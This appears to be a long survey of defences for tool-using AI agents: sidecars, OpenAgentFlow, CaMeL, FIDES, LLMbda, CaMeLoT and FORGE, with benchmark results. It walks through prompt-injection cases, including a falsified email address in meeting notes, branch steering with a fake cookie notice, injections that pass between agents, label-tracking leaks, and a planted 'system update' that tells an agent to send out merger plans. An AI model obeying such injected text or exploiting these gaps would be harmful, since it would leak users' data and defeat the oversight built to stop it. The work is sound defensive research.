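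To measure the effect of an outage, Casado and colleagues fetched 275 files in a row while crashing and restarting the controller. This took 26.2 seconds without a crash, 27.4 with one and 43.1 with four. They describe the slowdown as roughly 10 per cent per failure, although four crashes added 65 per cent. When they unplugged a network cable, all the flows that had used it needed new routes at once, and some packets were delayed by up to a second.

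Administrators found the network easier to run than they had expected, because they could add a rule in one place. The controller's log also let them trace faulty machines and malicious traffic to a particular computer or user.

Ethane could not control what permitted machines did with their connections. If machine A could talk to B and B could talk to C, B could relay messages from A to C even though the policy kept A and C apart. Casado and colleagues thought preventing this would probably require changing the operating system on each machine. Programs could also disguise their traffic by using a port that the policy reserved for web browsing.

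Ethane nevertheless had a large influence. In 2017 Casado and colleagues received a Test of Time Award from SIGCOMM, a leading networking conference, for the Ethane paper, which had "ushered in the age of Software-Defined Networking", in which software on a controller directs simple switches.

### One policy on several machines

The Stanford network had one decision point, the controller, and 19 enforcement points, the switches. The switches only matched packets against a table, so they could be simple and cheap, and nobody had to reconfigure them by hand when the policy changed. The complexity moved into the controller, which had about 45,000 lines of C++. Anderson required a reference monitor to be small enough to analyse in full, and the controller was far larger than people can easily analyse that way.

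A central decision point can run on several machines, but every copy must apply the same version of the policy. SANE's designers called their controller logically centralised but expected organisations to run several copies of it.

The Ethane paper describes three ways to arrange the copies. In the simplest, a backup holds the policy and the list of registered machines but not the record of who is logged in, so everyone must log in again after a crash. A backup that also copies the login records takes over faster and loses at most the latest ones. Several controllers can also run at the same time and share the requests, which adds capacity as well as resilience but requires them to keep their records consistent. The Stanford prototype used only the simplest arrangement, which partly explains the delays in the crash test.

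### A checkpoint beside every agent

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to agents' outgoing traffic. Each agent gets a sidecar, a separate program that runs next to it and intercepts its tool calls, messages to other agents and requests to outside services. The sidecar can allow a request, remove sensitive parts of it, refuse it or ask a person. A control plane, which the agents cannot reach, holds the policy and distributes it to the sidecars.

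As in SANE, an agent starts with no permission to send anything. For each task, it receives narrow capabilities that specify a destination, a type of data and a purpose. One proposed check takes the sender, recipient, task and data labels as inputs. The agent could then send medical details to a health service but not to a restaurant-booking service, even if it is allowed to contact both.

The sidecar sends clear-cut requests to a rule engine. Fixed network rules cannot interpret content, so the sidecar sends the rest to a second component that weighs the user's intent and the agent's recent actions.

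Ethane's controller decides whether to allow each new flow, whereas this control plane takes no part in decisions while agents are running. A sidecar beside each agent makes them instead, using a shared policy. The agents can therefore keep running during a control plane outage, but their sidecars may go on applying an outdated policy.

All of this depends on the agent having no other way to reach the outside network. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) shows how to arrange that on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. Agents start with no network access. The administrator then opens routes to DNS (the service that looks up internet addresses), to a gateway and to a short list of outside hosts, typically just the model provider. Tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials for changing anything. The DNS route also needs care, because in the Claude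 Code leak of 2025 secrets were sent out inside DNS lookups.

Tran and colleagues present a reference design and report no experiments. The design covers only what agents send. Checking what they receive is much harder, because the sidecar would depend on information that senders could hide or fake.

### The end-to-end objection

Putting such checks in the network seems to violate the end-to-end argument, a principle of network design that Saltzer, Reed and Clark published in 1984. Under this principle, a function belongs at the endpoints of a connection if only they can perform it correctly and completely. A network can resend lost packets, but only the receiving program can confirm that a whole file has arrived intact. Similarly, an agent has the full conversation and the details of its task, while a sidecar has access to much less. By this argument, the agent should decide what is appropriate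 to send.

Tran and colleagues reply that the argument supports their design. The argument depends on whether the endpoint can do the whole job, and here the endpoint is the agent that the check is meant to constrain. An agent under an attacker's influence cannot reliably block its own leaks.

This is a good reason not to rely on the agent, but it doesn't show that a network check is complete. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate the context the agent supplies to the sidecar, even though they suggest that control outside the agent makes other controls unnecessary. The sidecar also can't control what an outside service does with the data it receives.

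The agent is only one endpoint of a connection. The other endpoint, such as a mail server or database, can also make its own checks, as the email program does in Fatmi's design. The end-to-end argument is a reason to put some of the enforcement there, where the action takes effect.

### OpenAgentFlow: one event format and a shared memory

Ethane could not stop a permitted machine from relaying messages, and agents relay information all the time. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an accounting agent that reads payroll data, a finance agent that puts some of it in a budget report, and a sales agent that emails the report to a customer. Each step is normal work for that agent, so only a system that has observed all three can detect the leak.

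OpenAgentFlow gives differently built agents one shared enforcement point. Just before an action takes effect, the system describes it in a common format called an AgentEvent, which records the session, agent, channel, action type, target, content, source of the data, any further context and the time. One rule can then cover both a tap on a phone screen and a call to a calendar service. The action itself keeps its original format and proceeds if the enforcement point allows it.

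The check has up to four stages:

1. Explicit rules cover forbidden targets, actions outside an agent's role and high-impact operations such as deletions.
2. The system compares the action's content with sensitive values that it saw earlier in the session.
3. A small language model judges actions that the rules have not settled.
4. A larger model reviews whatever remains unclear and anything that a rule has marked for review.

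In one worked example, an agent looks up a contact, and the system records the phone number in the result. When an agent later tries to write that number into a calendar note, the enforcement point blocks the request. It allows a version of the note without the number. The system keeps its record of the number, so it also blocks a later attempt to put the number in an alarm label. The system never relies on an agent to report where a value came from, because a compromised agent could report a false source.

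Chen and colleagues tested the system on 300 cases of their own and on 1,220 recorded actions from AgentDojo-Traj, a public benchmark. The table compares it with AgentSpec, an existing rule system for agents, and with the larger model judging every benchmark action by itself.

| Test and method | Correct verdicts | Unsafe actions stopped | Safe actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 cases: AgentSpec, current action only | 42.67% | 0% | 0% |
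| 300 cases: AgentSpec with session history | 93.00% | 94.19% | 8.59% |
| 300 cases: OpenAgentFlow | 94.00% | 95.35% | 7.81% |
| Benchmark: larger model alone | 91.48% | 98.58% | 11.41% |
| Benchmark: OpenAgentFlow | 97.62% | 96.59% | 1.96% |

On the 300 cases, AgentSpec did no better than having no check until it was given session history, which brought it within three cases of OpenAgentFlow. The gap was wider on a separate set of 200 threats, where OpenAgentFlow wrongly stopped 6.38 per cent of safe actions and AgentSpec 23.40 per cent. OpenAgentFlow's mistakes on the 300 cases were missing eight disguised leaks and treating ten harmless values, such as order numbers, as sensitive.

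The benchmark result depends much more on the models' judgement. OpenAgentFlow sent 502 of the 1,220 actions to the larger model, including 346 of the 352 unsafe ones. It stopped 17 safe actions, compared with about 99 when the same model judged every action. But it missed 12 unsafe actions, while the model alone missed about five. An organisation that fears leaks more than interruptions might prefer the model alone. Both test sets were fixed in advance, so they don't show how well the system would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

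Chen and colleagues also ran agents on an emulated Android phone. In the 98 runs that produced a usable record, the system blocked 82.5 per cent of the attacks and 3.45 per cent of the safe tasks. In some of the apparent misses, the agent strayed from the task and never carried out the planned attack.

When a verdict came from either of the rule stages, it took less than half a millisecond in 99 per cent of cases. These times don't include the larger model.

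The guarantee covers only actions that pass through the enforcement point, so developers have to add a hook to each screen controller, tool and service interface. The session memory likewise contains only values that passed through a hook. Ethane had a comparable gap wherever older switches remained in the network.

### Bottlenecks, outages and wrong rules

Ethane's controller was fast because its rules compared a few fixed fields. Judging an agent's action can depend on the task, the chain of delegation and the origin of the data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) estimates that this may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, enough to make checking every call a bottleneck. Agents make fewer requests than laptops because they spend seconds waiting for a model to reply, but a large fleet could still overload one decision point. An attacker could also overload it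 deliberately by inducing many borderline calls that need slow review. Ethane dealt with floods by limiting the requests from each machine and, if necessary, shutting off its port.

Sidecars spread the load of enforcing policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a mixed arrangement in which each sidecar applies local rules, such as removing personal details, and a central gateway applies rules that span several agents, such as a shared budget. A single gateway for all the rules is easier to run and audit, but every agent then depends on it. If it fails closed, as Fatmi's layer does, an outage stops every agent from acting.

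Running several gateways prevents this, but an agent with permission to make one payment could then present it to two gateways at once. Both would accept it unless they shared a record of its use. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system in which a gateway must mark a permission as used in a shared store before it acts. In 6,560 simultaneous attempts to use 82 permissions, exactly one attempt succeeded for each permission. The target was a mock-up, and all three copies of the store ran on one computer, so the test did not cover failures of the network between gateways.

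Replicating the controller doesn't protect against a bad rule, because every copy will apply it. A mistake in a central policy can affect every agent, whereas a mistake on one router in an older network might affect only part of a building. When He and Yu deliberately installed a policy that was too permissive, their gateway followed it and authorised a harmful change. An overly strict rule can also affect every agent. One rule that Chen and colleagues added to OpenAgentFlow to catch phone numbers also matched short strings of digits.

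With central control, a correction also reaches every agent at once. In six basic tests, new OpenAgentFlow rules took effect without any change to the agents. Fatmi's layer lets administrators try a new policy on recorded requests first, which can reduce the risk of a mistake.

### What caching does to complete mediation

A decision point can also save time by reusing its earlier verdicts. Ethane relied on this heavily, since a switch's table entry is a stored verdict that covers every later packet in the flow. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against this practice. Each request still passes a check, but the check may reflect an old policy.

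*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) measured this effect in a system for sharing data between organisations. When the system evaluated the policy for every action, the median decision took 19 milliseconds, and the first refusal came 34 milliseconds after an administrator revoked access. When it cached decisions for five seconds, the first refusal came after 5,025 milliseconds, and the system permitted 99 actions in the meantime. The number of actions a system could permit after access is revoked is roughly the cache's lifetime multiplied by the agent's request rate, so a fast agent needs a shorter cache lifetime.

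Agents that keep their own copy of the rules have a similar problem. In *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), agents working from a cached policy broke the current one in 120 of 240 runs, compared with 1 of 240 when they reread the policy first. In 120 cases where the new policy called for a particular action, agents proposed it every time after rereading and never when working from the old policy, so refusing the outdated proposals was not enough to get the work done.

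One remedy is to tell every cache when a permission changes, but some may not get the message. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) gives an example with eight tool gateways, four of which keep the old permission after a revocation and can still change files and a database. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) points out that if the administrator waits for every cache to confirm, a single offline agent can hold up the whole process or cause it to fail open.

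*ARACDE* (2026), a design for databases, cancels a policy change if a confirmation is missing. This keeps the caches consistent, but if the change was a revocation, one unreachable database leaves the old permission in force everywhere.

Fatmi allows a cached verdict only for the same action under the same policy version and system state, so any policy change invalidates the verdict. The layer still has to detect that change, so KedgeFlow's gateway checks the current policy again just before it sends a request to the target. The extra check is usually worth the delay for a payment or a deletion, but an agent that reads a public calendar can safely use a verdict that is a few seconds old.

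## CaMeL: an interpreter between the model and its tools

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") runs an agent's whole plan as a program inside its own interpreter and records where each value came from as the program computes it. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues from Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented CaMeL in March 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. OpenAgentFlow, by contrast, traces a value by comparing an action's content with earlier text, so it can miss a leak when an agent has reworded the text.

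### Planning without reading

In the eleven attacks on deployed agents, the model that chose the actions also read the attacker's text. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed dividing these jobs between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees the contents of emails, files or web pages. A quarantined model reads those contents and has no tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) explains that the quarantined model's answers go into a memory that the privileged model can use only by reference. For example, the privileged model can tell the system to show the user "summary 1" without reading the summary.

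CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole plan at the start, as a program in a restricted form of Python. The interpreter runs the program, making the tool calls and querying the quarantined model wherever the program requires it. It stores each answer in a variable and does not show it to the privileged model.

An instruction hidden in a file therefore reaches only a model without tools, after the steps are already fixed. It can change that model's answer but can't add a tool call.

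The split also helps with privacy. The quarantined model may be small enough to run on the user's own machine, because extracting an address from a note is easier than writing a program. The company that runs the planning model would then see the request but none of the files.

### Sending Bob a document

In the CaMeL paper's main example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The user adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the name of the document. In simplified form, the planning model might write this program:

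```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
doc_name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(doc_name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The request alone is enough to work out these five steps. The planning model never learns the address or the name of the document.

The interpreter attaches a label to every value. These labels are CaMeL's capabilities, and they record a value's sources and who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. Suppose that everyone at the meeting can read and edit the notes, and that the user has already given Bob access to the document. The labels would look roughly like this:

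| Value | Sources | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | A file that several people can edit | Everyone at the meeting |
| `doc_name` | The notes, through the quarantined model | Everyone at the meeting |
| `address` | The notes, through the quarantined model | Everyone at the meeting |
| `document` | The user's drive, selected by `doc_name` | The user and Bob |

Suppose an attacker replaces Bob's address in the notes with their own. The quarantined model returns the false address, and the program runs the same five steps in the same order. Without labels, the last step would send the document to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues identified this flaw in the two-model pattern, and Willison (2025) accepted the criticism in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

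CaMeL's interpreter checks a policy before it makes a tool call. Each policy is a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns a verdict with a reason. An email policy might require that the recipient have permission to read the attachment. The attacker does not have that permission, so the interpreter refuses to send the message. The policy function is the decision point, and the interpreter is the enforcement point.

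An attacker could still get around this policy by changing the document's name instead of the address. Bob would then receive the wrong document if he had access to it. The policy would also block a legitimate request if Bob did not yet have access, which may be why he asked for the document.

Willison describes a different policy, under which the system automatically sends email only to known, trusted addresses and the user must approve any other. Email to the false address would need approval, but so would email to Bob's real address if he were a new contact.

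Labels also protect private data that the plan legitimately uses. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a plan reads Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, has the quarantined model draft a reply using both, and sends the reply. An injection in the email makes the model quote the notes. The plan runs as written and the reply goes to the correct recipient, so a policy can block the reply only if it inherits a private label from the notes.

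### AgentDojo and the 77 per cent figure

The standard test for such systems is *AgentDojo* (2024), which contains 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the chat program Slack. It launched with 629 attack cases, and a later version described in *SecOPD* (2026) has 949. It measures how often an agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal, which can happen even in a run where the agent completes the user's task.

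*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) states that CaMeL solves 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks. The revised version of the CaMeL paper gives the same figure, compared with 84 per cent without a defence. The first version reported 67 per cent for CaMeL.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two attacks succeeded in the CaMeL paper's evaluation. In one, the user told the agent to make a payment as a document instructed, and the attacker had changed the document. The CaMeL paper treats this as outside what the system is meant to prevent. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching counted the quotation as a successful attack.

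The protection requires extra computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL with GPT-4o needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task.

Other teams have obtained much lower task scores for CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, ran an adapted version of CaMeL's code on the original suite. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL solved only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw solved 59. A competitor's adaptation may understate CaMeL's performance, but Garby and colleagues also found low scores, and their tests on the banking tasks suggest a reason.

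| Model running CaMeL | Policies | Ordinary tasks solved | Attacks that succeeded in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

The suite has only 16 banking tasks, which the team ran three times each, so the margins of error are wide. Still, turning on the policies cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. Many banking tasks require the agent to act on the contents of a file, which a policy against untrusted data forbids. The 77 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to what an organisation would get with its own policies.

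Separating planning from reading stops most of these attacks by itself. In 97 of the 144 banking pairs of task and attack, the attacker needs a step that an ordinary plan for the task would never contain. Two of these attacks still succeeded with policies off. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the planning model wrote a loop that let the file control the steps by turning each instruction in it into a matching tool call.

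A perfect security score on AgentDojo also means less than it did in 2025. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on a multi-agent version of the suite, and none of the 949 attacks succeeded even without CaMeL. They caution that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, might still work. The case for CaMeL is that its limits on the agent's steps do not depend on how well the model resists attacks, and a fixed set of attacks cannot test that independence.

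### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

CaMeL's program can contain branches. If a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar, the planning model can write the calendar step in advance and have it run only if the quarantined model finds a request. An attacker who sends a fake meeting request can trigger that step but cannot make the agent do anything that isn't in the program.

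CaMeL's approach fails when nobody can list the steps in advance. A user might ask an agent to complete today's items on a to-do list, or to read the open bug reports for a program and fix one. The planning model would need to read the list or the reports to know what to do, but CaMeL prevents it from reading them.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises AgentDojo and similar benchmarks for rarely including tasks in which the right actions depend on what the agent reads. A classification in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) implies that about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are of this kind. Most of these are in the banking and Slack settings, so an average over the whole suite hides much of the difficulty.

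FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, relaxes CaMeL's separation. Its planning model chooses one step at a time and receives the results of earlier steps, but FIDES substitutes variable names for any parts that are less trusted than the conversation so far. In a list of emails, for instance, the planning model might receive the dates but only variable names for the subjects and bodies.

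Each label in FIDES has two parts:

- Integrity records whether data is trusted. Anything computed from trusted and untrusted data together is untrusted.
- Confidentiality records who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a text that combines them.

The system then applies two main rules. An action with serious consequences must come from a trusted decision, and data may go only to people who are allowed to read it. The details vary by tool. For example, an agent may be allowed to send a message whose text came from an untrusted web page, as long as the decision to send it and the choice of recipient were trusted.

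When the next step depends on hidden text, the planning model can send the quarantined model a question with a restricted answer, such as yes or no. For the meeting request, it receives a yes, has the quarantined model put the details into a second variable, and passes that variable to the calendar without seeing the contents. A hostile email can make the answer wrong, but it can't send the planning model an instruction through a yes or no. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) uses the same approach to give a coding agent the type of bug a report describes without showing it the report.

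In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, after Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. None succeeded against FIDES with its policies on, and none against the ordinary agent once it had the same kind of policies. The difference was in the percentage of ordinary tasks each one solved:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
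|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted text made the policies hurt performance far less in three of the four settings. In the travel setting, most tools were allowed to run on untrusted data anyway, so hiding it only made the work harder. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, handled the variables better and raised FIDES's travel score to 68 per cent. The tests left out the restricted answers because most AgentDojo tasks did not need them, so they provide little evidence about the feature that is supposed to help most when the steps depend on the data.

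### Agents that operate a screen

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) kept the planning model of a computer-use agent from seeing the screen, although clicking and typing seem to require watching it constantly. The planning model writes a plan that covers many possible situations, such as a cookie notice blocking the page or a browser that is already open. A quarantined model looks at the screen, a separate check decides whether the expected situation has occurred, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. About half of each plan never ran.

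The team tested the defence on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. UI-TARS, a small open model, solved 60 of the 339 automatically graded tasks without the defence. With the defence and a frontier model as planner, it solved 51 at the first attempt and 77 within three attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse with the defence, solving 31 of 109 tasks that it could solve without it at the first attempt and 62 within five. The paper's headline figures are based on the repeated attempts. They show an improvement of up to 19 per cent for small models and 57 per cent of performance retained for large ones. In practice, a person or program would have to recognise which attempt had worked, and failed attempts might already have changed the user's files.

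For this kind of work, CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it sent the whole history to the planning model at every step.

The remaining weakness is an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Almost any plan for web browsing includes a step that closes a cookie notice if one appears. The team added an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice to a web page. The quarantined model identified it as a real notice, so the agent followed its plan exactly and clicked through to a site of the attacker's choice.

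CaMeL's policies offer little help when an agent works by clicking on a screen. The interpreter can apply a policy to `send_email` because the name identifies the action, but `click(x, y)` might close a notice, delete a file or log in to a bank. The team tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code and using a second model to confirm each click. Versions of the attack got past both defences, and stricter checks blocked too many legitimate clicks.

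### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, an assumption that fails when the "user" is another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. A coordinating agent was told to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. It had a database agent fetch the records, had its quarantined model summarise them, and then passed a notification agent an instruction that contained the summary. Someone had planted a line in the database with an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

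The database agent and the coordinator treated the planted line as untrusted data, and neither changed its plan. But the notification agent received the line as part of its request, so its planning model read it and added an email to the outside address. Each agent had followed its own rules. The team proved that this weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more agents where a tool returns untrusted data and the agents can use one another's results in their instructions.

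Multi-CaMeL splits every message between agents into two parts. One holds the instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output, and the other holds data that the receiving agent's planning model cannot see. The interpreter enforces this split and passes the labels to the receiving agent. On the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with policies off and results averaged over five models, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL.

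CaMeL itself reduced the agents' usefulness more than the new rule did. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Models that plan better seem to lose less from not seeing the data.

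### Leaks through the program itself

CaMeL's interpreter monitors one run of a program at a time, so Schneider's limit on enforcing rules about information flow applies to it. Garby and colleagues describe a program that uses a secret bank balance to decide whether to run a step that changes a flag. If the step doesn't run, the interpreter never marks the flag as secret, even though the unchanged flag reveals something about the balance. A later step can then use the flag's value to decide whether to send an email, and the policy allows the email.

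An injection in a file can't make the planning model write such a program, because that model never reads the file. The danger is greater if the planning model itself is hostile or if a program leaks this way by accident.

CaMeL can also leak information when a program fails and the planning model tries again, because the retry loop runs outside the interpreter and does not track labels. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and enough attempts can reveal the whole secret. CaMeL censors error messages to limit this, but without a formal guarantee. Garby and colleagues also found a bug in which inserting an untrusted value into text made the interpreter treat it as trusted. The interpreter is part of the trusted computing base, so a bug like this can defeat a well-written policy.

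Their alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, with computer-checked proofs that its interpreter tracks labels correctly. When a program fails, the agent revises it in a practice environment with made-up data, and runs it on real data only once it works. With GPT-5.2 and enforcement on, the agent completed 75 per cent of the banking runs, twice CaMeL's score with policies. Across three models, the attacker succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs.

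Much of this usefulness depends on an exception that lets the plan explicitly endorse a piece of untrusted data, which means accepting it for a sensitive use such as a payment. Both successful attacks used this exception. The user had asked the agent to make whatever payment was listed in a file, and the attacker had changed the file. Without endorsement the attack failed, but the agent could not do the task even when the file was unaltered. The proofs also do not rule out one kind of leak, since an observer may learn something from whether a program finishes.

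FIDES offers a weaker guarantee by design. It controls direct data flows, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing this would mean banning almost every visible action after the agent has read anything secret. They also exclude side channels such as timing and the size of network messages.

### False answers and unwritten policies

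Fixed steps and labels don't guarantee that an agent's answers are true. A hostile email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the user will receive even though the plan ran correctly. Labels could warn the user that the text came from an untrusted source, but they can't show what is missing from it. Arunkumar and colleagues describe a similar problem in factories. An agent might report that a healthy machine has three operating cycles left, using data from an approved sensor and a tool it is allowed to call. A policy about sources would allow this, so their monitor also checks the number against how machines physically wear out.

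Somebody must also write the policies and decide which data to trust. The tests of FIDES avoided much of this difficulty. AgentDojo does not come with labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a type of field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. An organisation can't do the same because it has no list of future attacks. Willison, who had two decades of experience with application security, admitted that he still struggled with Amazon's cloud permission system, and was nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to think about policies.

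CaMeLoT makes some policies easier to express and check. CaMeL checks one tool call at a time while the program is running. Because the whole program exists before the first call, Nikolaou and colleagues check it in advance. CaMeLoT turns the program into a diagram of every path it could take, and a standard verification tool checks each path against the policy. For example, a security team might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If some path lacks the approval step, CaMeLoT rejects the plan before any tool runs and returns the faulty path to the planning model, which can then repair the plan.

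This approach can handle a kind of rule that Schneider's monitors cannot, such as a requirement that the agent eventually close or escalate every incident ticket it opens. CaMeLoT looks for a path through the plan on which the ticket stays open. It checks only the plan, so the ticket system could still fail when the agent tries to close the ticket. CaMeLoT also treats loops as if they could stop after any number of rounds, so it rejects some safe plans. A language model can help translate rules from plain English into the formal notation, but a person still has to confirm that the translation matches what the organisation meant.

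## FORGE: judging each action by the history behind it

Unlike CaMeL, which depends on a plan written before the agent has read anything, FORGE needs no plan and leaves the agent unchanged. The agent can read files, change its approach and call tools in any order, while software outside it records which events may have influenced which others. When the agent attempts an action with outside effects, a reference monitor checks the action's recorded history against a written policy. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), who describe FORGE in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Real-World Agentic Systems*, point out that rules based on an action's history matter most when several agents work together, because one agent's action may depend on something another did much earlier.

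### Recording what may have influenced what

FORGE records messages, tool calls and tool results, and gives each one an identifier as it appears. It links each event to the earlier events it came from. A tool result is linked to the call that requested it. A model's reply is linked to every message the model received, because nobody can tell from outside which parts the model used. The links form a graph, and the monitor can follow them back from any action to everything that may have influenced it.

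The agent does not report these links, so a hijacked agent cannot leave one out. Rewording a secret can defeat OpenAgentFlow but not FORGE, because FORGE follows the identifiers, not the wording.

FORGE collects the links by adding code around the functions that call models, send messages and run tools. Most agents get these functions from a shared framework, so one change to the framework covers every agent built on it. Palumbo and colleagues did this for the agent framework Langroid and for tau2, the software behind a customer-service benchmark. They also modified two common Python libraries for web requests, so that a tool using them cannot contact a server without the monitor detecting it.

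### A supplier's file, a secret and an email

In one test case, a user asks an assistant to summarise a supplier's conflicts of interest. The assistant opens a file about the supplier, XYZ Corp. After some harmless text, the file contains a fake system update saying that the security chief has approved an audit. The update includes instructions to read the company's secret merger plans and forward them to an outside address. The assistant reads the plans and tries to send the email.

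By then the record holds seven events: the user's request, the model's reply asking for the supplier's file, the text of that file, a second reply asking for the merger plans, the text of the plans, a third reply asking to send the email, and the email itself, which is still waiting. FORGE's policies are written in Datalog, a language from database research in which a program consists of facts and rules. In simplified form, the facts are:

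```
FileText("vendor_text", "xyz_corp.txt").
FileText("merger_text", "merger_plans.txt").
Untrusted("xyz_corp.txt").
Sensitive("merger_plans.txt").
Email("send", "auditor@xyz.com").
Outsider("auditor@xyz.com").
Depends("reply_2", "vendor_text").
Depends("merger_text", "reply_2").
Depends("reply_3", "merger_text").
Depends("send", "reply_3").
```

The organisation decides which files are untrusted or sensitive and who counts as an outsider. The other facts come from FORGE's record. The full graph has more links, including one from the third reply directly to the supplier's file, but these facts are enough to reach a verdict.

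The policy has six rules. The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a single letter can stand for anything.

```
1. Tainted(x)   :- FileText(x, f), Untrusted(f).
2. Tainted(x)   :- Depends(x, y), Tainted(y).
3. HasSecret(x) :- FileText(x, f), Sensitive(f).
4. HasSecret(x) :- Depends(x, y), HasSecret(y).
5. Deny(a)      :- Email(a, r), Outsider(r), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
6. Allow(a)     :- Email(a, r).
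```

An event is tainted if it is the text of an untrusted file, or if it depends on a tainted event. Secrets spread in the same way. The monitor applies the rules to the facts until nothing new follows:

| Line | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Tainted("vendor_text")` | Rule 1: the file is untrusted |
| 2 | `Tainted("reply_2")` | Rule 2, from line 1 |
| 3 | `Tainted("merger_text")` | Rule 2, from line 2 |
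| 4 | `Tainted("reply_3")` | Rule 2, from line 3 |
| 5 | `Tainted("send")` | Rule 2, from line 4 |
| 6 | `HasSecret("merger_text")` | Rule 3: the file is sensitive |
| 7 | `HasSecret("reply_3")` | Rule 4, from line 6 |
| 8 | `HasSecret("send")` | Rule 4, from line 7 |
| 9 | `Deny("send")` | Rule 5, from lines 5 and 8 and an outside recipient |
| 10 | `Allow("send")` | Rule 6: it is an email |

The policy has now produced both a Deny and an Allow. FORGE lets an action run only if the policy produces an Allow and no Deny, so it blocks the email.

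Suppose the auditor works for the company, so the fact `Outsider("auditor@xyz.com")` is missing. Lines 1 to 8 still follow, but line 9 does not, so the monitor sends the email. The supplier's file has then caused the agent to send an email the user never asked for. This policy stops secrets from leaving the company under an outsider's influence, but it has no rule against other effects of an injection.

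### Why the rules refer to themselves

Rules 2 and 4 are recursive: each uses its own conclusion as a condition. Without recursion, the policy would need one rule for events that depend directly on an untrusted file, another for events two links away, and so on. Nobody knows in advance how long the chain will be, especially when one agent summarises a file for a second agent, which then instructs a third.

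Management chains raise the same problem. Palumbo and colleagues give the example of an agent that submits requests to the US drug regulator, the FDA, and needs approval from someone above the requester in the company, whether a direct manager or someone several levels up. Two rules cover every case. The first says that a person supervises those they manage. The second is recursive and says that a person also supervises everyone those people supervise.

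The graph can also show that a required step took place and in the right order. In a trial with Microsoft's coding assistant VS Code Copilot Chat, FORGE blocked the agent from publishing code until the code had passed a security scan whose history included every recent edit. A scan run before an edit did not count, because its history could not include that edit. The agent wrote a search function with an SQL injection flaw, which its own tests missed, and tried to publish it. FORGE blocked the attempt, the agent ran the scan, and the scanner found the flaw. The agent then fixed the code, passed the scans and published it.

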